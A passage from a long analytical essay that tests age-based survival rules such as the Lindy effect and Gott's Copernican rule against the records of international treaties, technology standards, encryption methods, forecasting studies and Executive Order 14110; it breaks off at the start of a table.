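The first two cases show the effect of a shared cause most clearly. In January 2025 the United States had belonged to the WHO for more than 76 years and to the Paris agreement, which it had rejoined under President Biden, for just under four. Under the Copernican rule, the WHO membership had about a 1 per cent chance of ending within a year and the Paris membership about 20 per cent. Both memberships ended in January 2026, five days apart.

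For comparison, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits by all countries since 1914, or between four and five a year. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because many of the 66 bodies on the January list are UN offices, not organizations that states join. Even so, one memorandum covered several years' worth of exits at that rate.

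Other recent departures came in groups too. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rulers who had taken power since 2020, left ECOWAS together in January 2025. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) record more than 50 departures from regional organizations since 1945, including these three, and more than 120 threats to leave. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five left because of the threat from Russia, not because of a change of government.

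The evidence is less clear on whether a change of government generally raises the risk. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to abandon alliances early when the groups supporting the government changed, but in democracies such a change made no difference to the risk. The ECOWAS departures fit this pattern and the American ones do not. However, the paper covers only alliances, while the recent American record includes many agreements that a president can join or leave without a vote in Congress. The United States left the Paris agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time after a change of president.

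I think the American record is good evidence that a change of government in one large country can now raise the risk for many of its commitments at once, but much weaker evidence that the agreements themselves will end. The ABM and INF treaties ended when one party left, but the WHO and the Paris agreement continue without the United States. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical that withdrawals generally kill organizations. In a draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the risk that an organization dies rises with the share of members that leave, while the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival. This second result may be a selection effect, if dominant powers tend to leave organizations strong enough to resist them. Withdrawals are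 also often temporary. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and 2018 and returned both times.

A large member's departure may still push an organization towards disuse by reducing its funding. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth after losing its largest contributor. Gray found that organizations often die because they run short of money and members send ever more junior delegates, a decline that can take many years.

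When many organizations end at around the same time, the statistical case for any duration rule is weaker, because the usual tests treat each ending as independent evidence. There have been more than 300 intergovernmental organizations in recent decades. If they ended independently and at a steady rate, the share lost would typically vary by about two percentage points from one decade to the next. The actual share rose from 5 per cent in the 1980s to 18 per cent in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War affected many organizations at once.

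Suppose a country belongs to 60 agreements, and each membership has an independent 10 per cent chance of ending during a four-year presidential term. The country should lose about six memberships in a term, and almost always between two and ten. Now suppose the chance is 18 per cent under a president hostile to such agreements and 2 per cent under a friendly one, and each kind is equally likely to win. The average chance is still 10 per cent, but the country would lose about eleven memberships under a hostile president and about one under a friendly one. A life table compiled during a friendly presidency would then understate the risk under a hostile one by a factor of nine, however many agreements it covered.

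## Technology standards

Technology standards are published specifications that let different makers' products work together. A standard can last for decades simply because everyone else uses it, but a change in technology can end many standards at once, just as a change of government can end a country's membership of dozens of organizations.

Taleb counts technologies among the nonperishable things whose remaining life expectancy grows with age, so someone who knows only the ages of two technologies should expect the older one to last longer. When readers pointed to dying technologies such as landline telephones, he replied that the effect concerns averages, and that nobody who knows a forty-year-old has terminal cancer would still rely on an ordinary insurance table. He also thought that technologies prone to ageing have mostly disappeared already, which is a version of the mixture mechanism.

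### Bathing machines

The online essay *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the Lindy effect on the wooden carts in which swimmers once changed on the beach, though Taleb is right that a single case proves little. The earliest evidence of bathing machines is an engraving from 1735, and they had almost vanished by the early 1920s, a lifespan of about 185 years. The essay imagines someone predicting every year that bathing machines are halfway through their life, and counts a prediction as correct if the total lifespan it implies is within 25 per cent of the true one. These predictions were correct from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the time. Predicting a total lifespan of 1.25 times the present age worked best, and was correct 40 per cent of the time.

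These percentages would be the same for any technology. Doubling a technology's age gives a figure within 25 per cent of its full lifespan whenever the age is between three eighths and five eighths of that lifespan. That range is a quarter of any lifespan, so a test of the Lindy effect needs data on many lifespans.

### Formal standards

PERINORM, a database of the dates on which standards bodies released and withdrew their documents, is the largest record of standards' lifespans. Knut Blind used it for an early survival study, *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*. He found that how long a standard survived depended on how fast its technology was developing, on the country, and on whether it replaced an earlier document.

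In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Pohlmann and Blind tracked 3,551 international standards for information and communication technology, issued between 1988 and 2008, until 2010. They distinguish two kinds of change. In an upgrade, a new version succeeds the old one, as when the 2000 edition of the MPEG2 video standard succeeded the 1996 edition and remained compatible with it. In a replacement, the standards body withdraws the last version without a direct successor.

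Over about 36,000 standard-years of observation, 367 standards and 1,709 versions were withdrawn, an average hazard of about 1.0 per cent a year for standards and 4.7 per cent for versions. If those rates were constant, the median remaining life would be nearly 70 years for a standard and 15 for a version. The table compares the chances of lasting another ten years under the same assumption.

| Present age | Copernican rule | Version of a standard | Standard as a whole |
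|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 62% | 90% |
| 5 years | 33% | 62% | 90% |
| 12 years | 55% | 62% | 90% |

The rule greatly underestimates the remaining life of young standards and is nearly right for twelve-year-old versions. If the hazard stayed constant, the rule would overestimate the remaining life of versions older than about 16 years. The study doesn't establish whether the hazard is constant, because it uses the same kind of hazard model as the Broadway research. No standard in the sample was more than 22 years old, so the 70-year median is an extrapolation. Regular reviews may also make the hazard uneven. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and the committee then confirms, revises or withdraws it.

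The study focuses on essential patents, which anyone who implements the standard must infringe or license. Versions of standards with at least one such patent were withdrawn at a rate more than 40 per cent higher than versions of other standards, yet the standards themselves lasted longer. A patent holder collects royalties for as long as the standard is in use, so it has a reason to keep improving the standard and to resist a replacement built on someone else's technology. The effect on upgrades was weaker when many firms shared the patents, since each could leave improvements to the others.

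Knowing about patents would therefore shift a forecast, but in opposite directions for a version and for the standard as a whole. It is less certain how much of the difference the patents themselves cause. Baron and colleagues matched patented standards with similar unpatented ones, but concede that important standards may attract both patents and upgrades. An earlier version of the study (Baron, Blind and Pohlmann 2011), covering more than 6,000 standards, found that patents reduced the risk of replacement only in the first three years.

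### Facts that go out of date

Recorded facts, a related class, provide better evidence on the shape of the hazard. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) measured how long values in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, lasted before meaningfully different ones replaced them. One data set contained 11,157 facts from up to 50 revisions each of 107 Wikipedia articles.

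Karhade grouped the facts by how they behaved over time and fitted a Weibull distribution to each group. A Weibull shape below 1 means the hazard falls with age, and the shape was between 0.17 and 0.70 in the Wikipedia groups where facts had been replaced. Log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve, usually fitted better. Their hazard rises briefly and then falls, so the Lindy effect begins only after the peak.

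If things become less likely to end as they age, their median remaining life rises with age, as the broad version of Lindy predicts, but it need not equal their age, as the Copernican rule predicts. For example, in a group of facts whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 100 days, the median remaining life is about 90 days for a fact aged 10 days, 290 days for one aged 300 days and 810 days for one aged 3,000 days. The Copernican estimate is nine times too short for the youngest fact, about right for the middle one and nearly four times too long for the oldest.

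The type of fact matters far more than its age. Wikipedia's opening sentences lasted a median of 43 days, while no article category in the sample changed at all. In a test on simulated data, a search system that used a single rate to discount all facts by age ranked results 18 times worse than one that ignored age. Using separate rates for each type, setting and subject only made the results about as good as ignoring age.

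Karhade also found a falling hazard in nine of ten groups of medical records, but a simulator generated those records, so they partly reflect its designers' rules. The Wikipedia result is firmer, but it concerns edits, and rewriting a technology's description doesn't end the technology. A reworded opening sentence can count as a replacement even if the subject hasn't changed.

### Withdrawn but still in use

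A standard can be formally withdrawn long before or long after people stop using it. Baron and colleagues note that standards bodies generally leave an old standard in place for some time after a new generation appears, as happened with GSM and UMTS, the second- and third-generation mobile phone standards. In Germany, GSM outlasted its successor, as a rule based on age would have predicted. The country's network operators switched off UMTS in 2021, about 17 years after its launch there, and kept GSM, which had started in 1992.

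The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has at least three possible end dates. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew the standard in 2005. But Triple DES, which applies the same cipher three times, remained an approved way to encrypt data until the end of 2023. The standard was therefore 21, 28 or 46 years old when it ended, depending on the definition. A Copernican estimate made just before the 1998 demonstration would have had a median end date of 2019, which is 21 years too late for the first date, 14 years too late for the second and four years too early for the third.

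### Lock-in

Old standards survive because of lock-in, which makes a choice harder to reverse as more products depend on it. The economist Brian Arthur described this process in 1989. A user gains little by switching alone to a better standard, because its value depends on how many others have switched, so everyone may wait even if all would prefer the new one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in the 1980s that this coordination failure can keep an inferior standard in place. A standards body can help by agreeing on a change for everyone.

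Lock-in can produce a Lindy effect, since an older standard usually has more equipment built on it. But the protection comes from the number of users, which a forecaster can often estimate directly. The internet's addressing system, IPv4, dates from 1981, and engineers published its intended successor, IPv6, in 1995. Thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6.

Encryption has strong lock-in because both ends of a connection must support the same method. Hardware adds to the delay because people who run military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment going for decades (Hurst 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Systems that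 check identities must also drop the old method, because they are secure only when they no longer accept any vulnerable one (Valsorda 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

### RSA and its timetable

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, was the first fully practical public-key method. Such methods let people exchange secrets without first sharing a key. RSA became public in 1977, the same year as DES, and its security rests on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. It is 49 years old in December 2026, so the Copernican rule gives a median of 49 more years, to about 2075, and a 50 per cent interval from 2043 to 2173. Under the same rule, the chance that RSA will be gone by the end of 2035, nine years from now, is 9/(49 + 9), or about 16 per cent.

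*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft NIST report, sets out a timetable for moving to methods that should resist quantum computers. According to the table reproduced in *NIST's Roadmap*, RSA signatures at the 112-bit security level, which includes the common 2,048-bit keys, become deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. Stronger RSA keys also become disallowed after 2035. Encryption Consulting explains that a deprecated method is discouraged but still permitted, whereas systems that follow NIST's rules may not use a disallowed one.

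The same deadline applies to elliptic-curve methods, which are younger than RSA and need much shorter keys. One of the replacements is ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard that NIST published in 2024.

| Method | Public since | Copernican chance of being gone by the end of 2035 | NIST's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1977 | 16% | disallowed after 2035 |
| ECDSA (elliptic-curve signatures) | 1992 | 21% | disallowed after 2035 |
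| EdDSA (newer elliptic-curve signatures) | 2011 | 38% | disallowed after 2035 |
| ML-KEM | 2024 | about 80% | approved replacement |

The rule gives the newest method the worst prospects and the oldest the best, which is the reverse of NIST's plan. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both the factoring problem behind RSA and the related problem behind elliptic curves. Such a machine would break methods aged 15 and 49 alike, so NIST is retiring them together, regardless of age.

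The timetable is probably a better forecast of when RSA will lose official approval than of when people will stop using it. The draft is guidance and doesn't bind anyone, as Encryption Consulting notes, but US budget officials have also set 2035 as the date for federal agencies to finish moving. The chance that RSA loses official approval by then is therefore far higher than 16 per cent. The chance that all use ends by then is probably lower than 16 per cent, because other old standards have stayed in use long after they were withdrawn.

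Official plans can also fail. In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves, according to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Ten years later, worried about quantum computers, the agency advised those who had not yet moved to wait for the next generation of algorithms. RSA was 28 years old in 2005, so under the Copernican rule it had a 57 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. Someone relying on the NSA's advice would probably have estimated a lower chance.

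RSA has also survived partly because its users can lengthen the keys. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999 and a 768-bit one in 2009, and each time users could move to longer keys while keeping the method. DES had a fixed key of 56 bits. The two methods were the same age, so a forecaster in 1990 could not have used age to predict which would last longer, but could have used the difference in their keys.

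### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that weakened some encryption in use, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

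Outsiders have had to infer which methods are affected. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, noticed that the NSA's list of methods to look for included the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. He concluded that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that RSA with 3,072-bit keys might serve as a stopgap. Bellovin took RSA's continued acceptance as a sign that the AI systems had made no progress on factoring. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits and the larger curves, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed on the matter, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

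The public evidence slightly favours Valsorda's reading, but Prince has information the others lack. A forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance that the 256-bit curves will leave widespread use within a few years, and raise the estimate for RSA by less. The Copernican rule gives EdDSA about a 6 per cent chance of ending within a year, the same as on the day before the warning.

Even a broken curve could remain in use for years as part of the method that replaces it. To save time, the NSA now accepts a hybrid of ML-KEM and one of the suspect 256-bit curves, because that combination is already widely available. An attacker would have to break both parts.

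### Counting attacks instead of years

Cryptographers treat age as evidence. Systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", as Anthropic and OpenAI put it. Young methods can fail suddenly. In July 2022 NIST selected SIKE, a scheme based on an eleven-year-old idea, for further study, and within weeks two researchers had broken it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians have worked on factoring, the problem RSA relies on, for about 350 years by Bellovin's count. Using the age of the problem instead of the age of RSA lowers the Copernican chance of RSA ending by 2035 from 16 to 2.5 per cent.

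This trust comes from the effort people have spent on attacks, which years measure only roughly. If that effort was steady from 1977 to 2026 and AI raises it tenfold from now on, the next nine years would contain as much effort as 90 earlier ones. If the chance of a break depends on total effort, applying the Copernican rule to effort instead of time gives RSA a 90/(49 + 90), or 65 per cent, chance of being broken by the end of 2035. The figure is only an illustration, because the tenfold increase is invented and a large part of the past effort came in a few productive decades. But a forecast based on calendar age would leave out AI's growing ability to analyse cryptography, and NIST (2026) has called it urgent to re-evaluate projections in light of that change.

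## Age rules compared with expert and crowd forecasts

Cryptographers who expect some elliptic curves to disappear before RSA are using knowledge that an age rule leaves out. Researchers have tested predictions that draw on such knowledge, both students' guesses about how long everyday things last and political forecasts by experts, tournament forecasters and AI systems. These studies did not test an age rule alongside the predictions, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from their results.

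### Students and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict the full length of something from how far it had already gone. For example, students predicted the length of a poem after a friend quoted line 5, or the total time a member of the US House of Representatives would serve after 15 years there. Each student answered one question on each of five subjects, and the starting figure varied between students. They were told to give their intuitions rather than calculate.

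For most subjects Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real records, including those of 5,302 films, 2,150 members of Congress and 126 pharaohs. They combined each distribution with Gott's assumption that we observe at a random moment, and took the median of the result as the best possible guess. For bell-shaped quantities such as human lifespans, the guess stays near the average until the present figure gets close to it, and then slightly exceeds the present figure. For power laws, the guess is a fixed multiple of the present figure. If the share of totals close to T is proportional to 1/T^γ, the multiple is 2^(1/γ). For film takings this is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $40 million should reach about $60 million. Gott's prior has a γ of 1, which gives a multiple of 2. For terms in Congress and pharaohs' reigns, which follow a humped curve called an Erlang distribution, the guess adds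 a fixed number of years to the present figure.

The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best guess for lifespans, film running times, film takings, lengths of poems and terms in Congress. Their predictions were also close for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve. Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped a question about marriages because 52 per cent of the students answered that a marriage lasts for ever. They concluded that no single prior like Gott's fits the answers on every subject.

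The students did worst on pharaohs, where their predictions had the right form but were too long. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, and an Erlang distribution based on that answer closely reproduced the first group's predictions. The table shows the median further reign under each approach. The last column adds Caves's correction for length bias, which makes the best guess the same as the life table's.

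| Years on the throne | Copernican rule | Griffiths and Tenenbaum's best guess | Implied by a typical reign of 30 years | Life table fitted to the same records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 more | 6.5 more | 12.4 more | 15 more |
| 7 | 7 more | 6.5 more | 12.4 more | 11 more |
| 23 | 23 more | 6.5 more | 12.4 more | 9 more |

If Caves is right, the students' predictions for pharaohs in the first years of their reigns were better than the benchmark used to judge those predictions wrong. But their accuracy would be partly luck, since the typical reign in the records was about 16 years.

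Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and did not shorten the reigns enough. Someone forecasting the life of an unfamiliar institution faces the same difficulty. A comparison class usually suggests the right form of prediction, such as adding a constant or multiplying, but a poorly chosen class can still make the estimate twice as long as it should be. The Copernican rule needs no comparison class because it always doubles the current age, but doubling is the wrong form of prediction for pharaohs' reigns, time served in Congress and human lifespans.

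The experiment is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems, since each student answered only one question per subject. The median of many answers can be accurate even if each person knows only a few examples, because their errors cancel out.

### Political experts and extrapolation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasting and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Cato Unbound reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who combine many small pieces of information,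 did better than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

Tetlock found that experts had trouble beating base rates, the frequencies with which events normally happen, on subjects including leader turnover. Unlike an age rule, a base rate gives a leader the same chance of losing office whether he took power last year or twenty years ago. The result therefore shows that a single frequency for the whole class is hard to beat, but leaves open whether a life table or an age rule, both of which use a leader's time in office, would do better.

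Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In both years, forecasters estimated the chance that each listed country would declare itself a nuclear power after a verified test. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

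| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Always predict no change | Predict the true base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
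| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in proliferation beat both the generalists and the base rate when forecasting 10 and 25 years ahead. They had given the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years an average chance of 72 per cent, compared with 52 per cent from the generalists. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but the specialists were no better than the generalists. The base rate was harder to beat than any available when the forecasts were made, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what happened afterwards.

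Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to predict proliferation, such as whether a country has a weapons programme and whether it feels its existence is threatened. Specialists knew the answers in 1997. There may be no similarly short list of questions for predicting border changes.

The study is small, and 65 per cent of the answers were zero because the scale allowed only steps of ten percentage points. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects on purpose, to give the forecasters a chance, so the results don't show that experts can forecast 25 years ahead in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a later tournament with 169 participants, in which specialists did about as well on 38 questions as superforecasters,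 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

Nobody scored an age rule on the 1997 border questions, but a rough check is possible for six of them, Russia's borders with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. All six had become international borders in 1991, so they were about six years old, and the Copernican rule gave each an 81 per cent chance of changing within 25 years. Only Ukraine's changed, which gives the rule a Brier score of 0.55. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would have scored better, at 0.25. The six cases are not independent, since Russia is on one side of every border, but the rule failed here for the same reason it fails with young companies and young constitutions, which is that it gives anything that started recently a high chance of ending soon.

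### Does the risk build up fast enough?

If a border has a 20 per cent chance of changing within five years and the yearly risk is constant, its chance is 36 per cent over ten years and 67 per cent over twenty-five. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10 per cent or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. Tetlock and colleagues favour the explanation that people stay too close to their first answer.

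A forecaster who believed in a Lindy effect would give similar answers for a different reason. Under the Copernican rule, something with a 20 per cent chance of ending within five years is twenty years old. Its chance of ending is 33 per cent within ten years and 56 per cent within twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues consider whether the risk changed over time, but reject this for the years from 1997 to 2022. The proliferation specialists, who were the most accurate group, also came closest to the constant-risk figures.

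### Counting past events

Laplace's rule of succession needs a count of trials, so its estimate for a period of time depends on how that period is divided. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The rule gives a two-thirds chance of another decade without one if the past decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52 per cent, if it counts as ten yearly trials.

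Sevilla and Erdil remove the problem by starting from a yearly rate, λ, with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which stays the same whether one measures time in days or decades. The chance of no event in the next t years at a known rate is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the rates that remain plausible after S events in T years gives

(1 + t/T)^(−S).

This version applies to a record that starts with its first known event. For a period fixed in advance, they recommend an exponent of −(S+1). If no events have occurred, the calculation doesn't work, so they add one imaginary event, which gives (1 + t/T)^(−1).

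The Copernican rule is the case of one event, S = 1. If that event is the founding of an institution T years ago, the chance that the institution lasts another t years is T/(T + t), which is Gott's 1/(1 + Y) with Y = t/T.

When the record includes several events, the formula uses an institution's predecessors as well as its age. France's Fifth Republic, for example, began in 1958 and is 68 years old. If each change of regime counts as an event, leaving out Napoleon's brief return in 1815, France has founded eleven regimes starting with the First Republic in 1792, five of them since 1870. The result therefore depends on whether the record starts in 1792 or 1870.

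| Record starts in | Regimes founded | Chance that the Fifth Republic ends within ten years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1 | 13% | 68 years |
| 1870 | 5 | 27% | 23 years |
| 1792 | 11 | 37% | 15 years |

The first row is the Copernican rule. As the number of events grows, the formula becomes an estimate of a constant yearly rate, and the age of the present regime matters less. The last row suits someone who thinks French regimes share one constant risk. But the Fifth Republic has outlasted all its predecessors except the Third, and anyone who thinks it is sturdier than the others should give its own 68 years more weight. Choosing between these views requires a judgment about which regimes belong in the comparison class, which the formula does not provide.

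Sevilla and Erdil are also inconsistent about the exponent. Chile had three very large earthquakes in the twelve years before they wrote, and their recommended formula gives a 23 per cent chance of none in the following seven and a half years. Their worked example gets 38 per cent because it leaves out the imaginary event, which makes the exponent 2 instead of 3. Leaving out that event would also lower the last two French figures to 22 and 34 per cent.

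They warn that the formula is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait but the record is still short, as with a new treaty or constitution. In such cases, they recommend setting the prior from background information, as the researcher Tom Davidson does when he chooses a first-year probability from comparable classes.

Forecasters have rarely checked whether such rules work across many cases. Sempere (2023) planned to apply Laplace's rule to a list of mathematical conjectures and count how many had been resolved after three, five and ten years. If the number fell outside the 99 per cent interval, he would trust the rule less in other fields. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI systems can now solve important open problems. This may make the result hard to interpret, because a sudden rise in solutions would break the assumption of a steady rate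 for all the conjectures at once.

### "Will it end by this date?"

Questions in forecasting tournaments are usually about whether an event will happen by a deadline, and seldom about how long something will last. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes "Will Nicolás Maduro be president of Venezuela on 11 January 2025?" An age rule can give a probability for any such question. If a thing is a years old and the deadline is d years away, the Copernican chance that it ends by the deadline is d/(a + d). Maduro had been president for more than eleven years, so with six weeks to go the rule gave about a 1 per cent chance that he would be out. But his term ended on 10 January after a disputed election, and the question was really whether he would hand over power that day.

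Question writers choose which institutions appear in a forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that, in the tournament US intelligence researchers ran from 2011 to 2015, organizers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent. A leader or treaty therefore appears mainly when something already threatens it. The hazard for these cases is much higher than for the whole class, and neither an age rule nor a life table accounts for that.

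Forecasters do not consistently overrate change. In the long-range study, they put the chance of proliferation about two percentage points too high on average and the chance of border changes about two points too low. On the online markets in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), questions about whether something will happen resolved "yes" less than half the time. Traders seemed to know this, as they moved prices on outside events an average of 4.5 points towards "no" from the default of 50 per cent in the first day. A week before closing, events priced at 50 per cent happened 48 per cent of the time. The main exception was people's own goals, which came true only 39 per cent of the time at the same price.

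Crowd forecasts may also err on long shots, because bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites several competing explanations for this bias. When the long shot is the fall of a government within a month, the bias makes change look more likely than it is. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, steers its own AI forecasters the other way, with a standard prompt saying that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". An age rule also favors the status quo for something old, but it favors change for something new.

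AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on these platforms. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark.

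The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of past forecasts. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. *The copier line* compares ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices the benchmark gave them. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Where a liquid market exists on the end of an institution or regime, its price is therefore hard to beat.

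These tournaments mix forecasts of elections, company results, wars and sports, mostly a few months ahead. Their overall scores show that informed forecasting works well at short range, but they don't separate out the endings of institutions, and they give little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, where people usually apply age rules.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have scored an age rule against human or AI forecasters on the endings of institutions. The quickest way to fill the gap would be to take archived tournament questions about endings, look up when each institution began, and score the age rule's forecast, d/(a + d), against the crowd's forecast from the same day. This test would favour the crowd, because the archived questions are largely about institutions that were in the news. Older long-range predictions are not much help either, because Open Philanthropy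 found that many are too imprecise to score easily.

A fair test would start from complete lists, such as every government, constitution, treaty, international organization and listed company that existed on one date. Researchers would draw equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old cases from each list, because errors at different ages can cancel out in a plain snapshot. They would decide in advance what counts as an end and how to treat mergers and renamings. The test should compare forecasts made on the same day by the Copernican rule, a life table for each class, a constant prediction of no change, specialists, a crowd and an AI system. Some forecasters should see only the class and age of each case, and others its name as well, to measure separately how much knowledge of the class and knowledge of the case improve forecasts.

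Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists expert, community and AI probabilities for the same events, and adding a column for an age rule would take a few minutes. Getting enough cases to compare the forecasts is harder. Suppose that sixty-year-old institutions of some class have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, while the Copernican rule gives them 1.6 per cent. Over one year, the two forecasts would differ so little in Brier score that it would take about 1,300 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Over ten years, when the true chance is 40 per cent and the rule gives 14 per cent, about 115 cases would be enough.

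The one-year version is feasible, because in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Both figures hold only if the cases end independently. One war or change of government can end dozens of agreements at once, so the test would need more cases, spread over many countries, and would have to be repeated from several starting dates.

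## AI laws, policies and laboratories

Nobody has run a full test of age-based estimates against informed forecasts, but AI policy allows a small test because most AI rules date from 2023 or later and several have already ended. One that ended was an American executive order whose survival depended on an election, and betting markets gave odds on that election every day.

### Executive Order 14110

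President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, so it lasted 448 days.

On its first anniversary the order was 366 days old, and it ended 82 days later. The Copernican rule gave it an 82/(366 + 82), or 18 per cent, chance of ending within that time. The median estimate for its end was 31 October 2025, and the 50 per cent interval ran from 1 March 2025 to early November 2027. The order ended 40 days before that interval began, but within the 95 per cent interval, which ran from 8 November 2024 to 2063.

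Someone who followed American politics could have split the forecast into two questions, the first being whether Trump would win the election on 5 November. *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch* (Ma, 2024) reports that on 29 October his odds were as high as 64.6 per cent on the betting exchange Kalshi and stood at 68 per cent at Interactive Brokers. The polling analysts at 538 gave him a 53 in 100 chance. By 3 November the two markets had fallen to 51 and 54 per cent.

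The second question was whether Trump, if he won, would revoke the order on his first day. Past practice suggested that he wouldn't. About three quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked, and new presidents had usually cancelled only a few of their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's in his first year, Obama nine of Bush's and Trump eleven of Obama's. But Trump had told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel this order "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024), and Fortune (2024) reported that the promise to repeal it was in the Republican platform by July 2024.

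If the promise made a first-day revocation 80 per cent likely after a Trump victory, the overall chance of one, as of the anniversary, was 42 to 54 per cent, depending on the election odds used. The 80 per cent is a judgment, and someone who put more weight on past practice would have chosen a lower figure.

| Date | Age of the order | Copernican chance of ending by 20 January 2025 | Chance from the election and the promise |
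|---|---|---|---|
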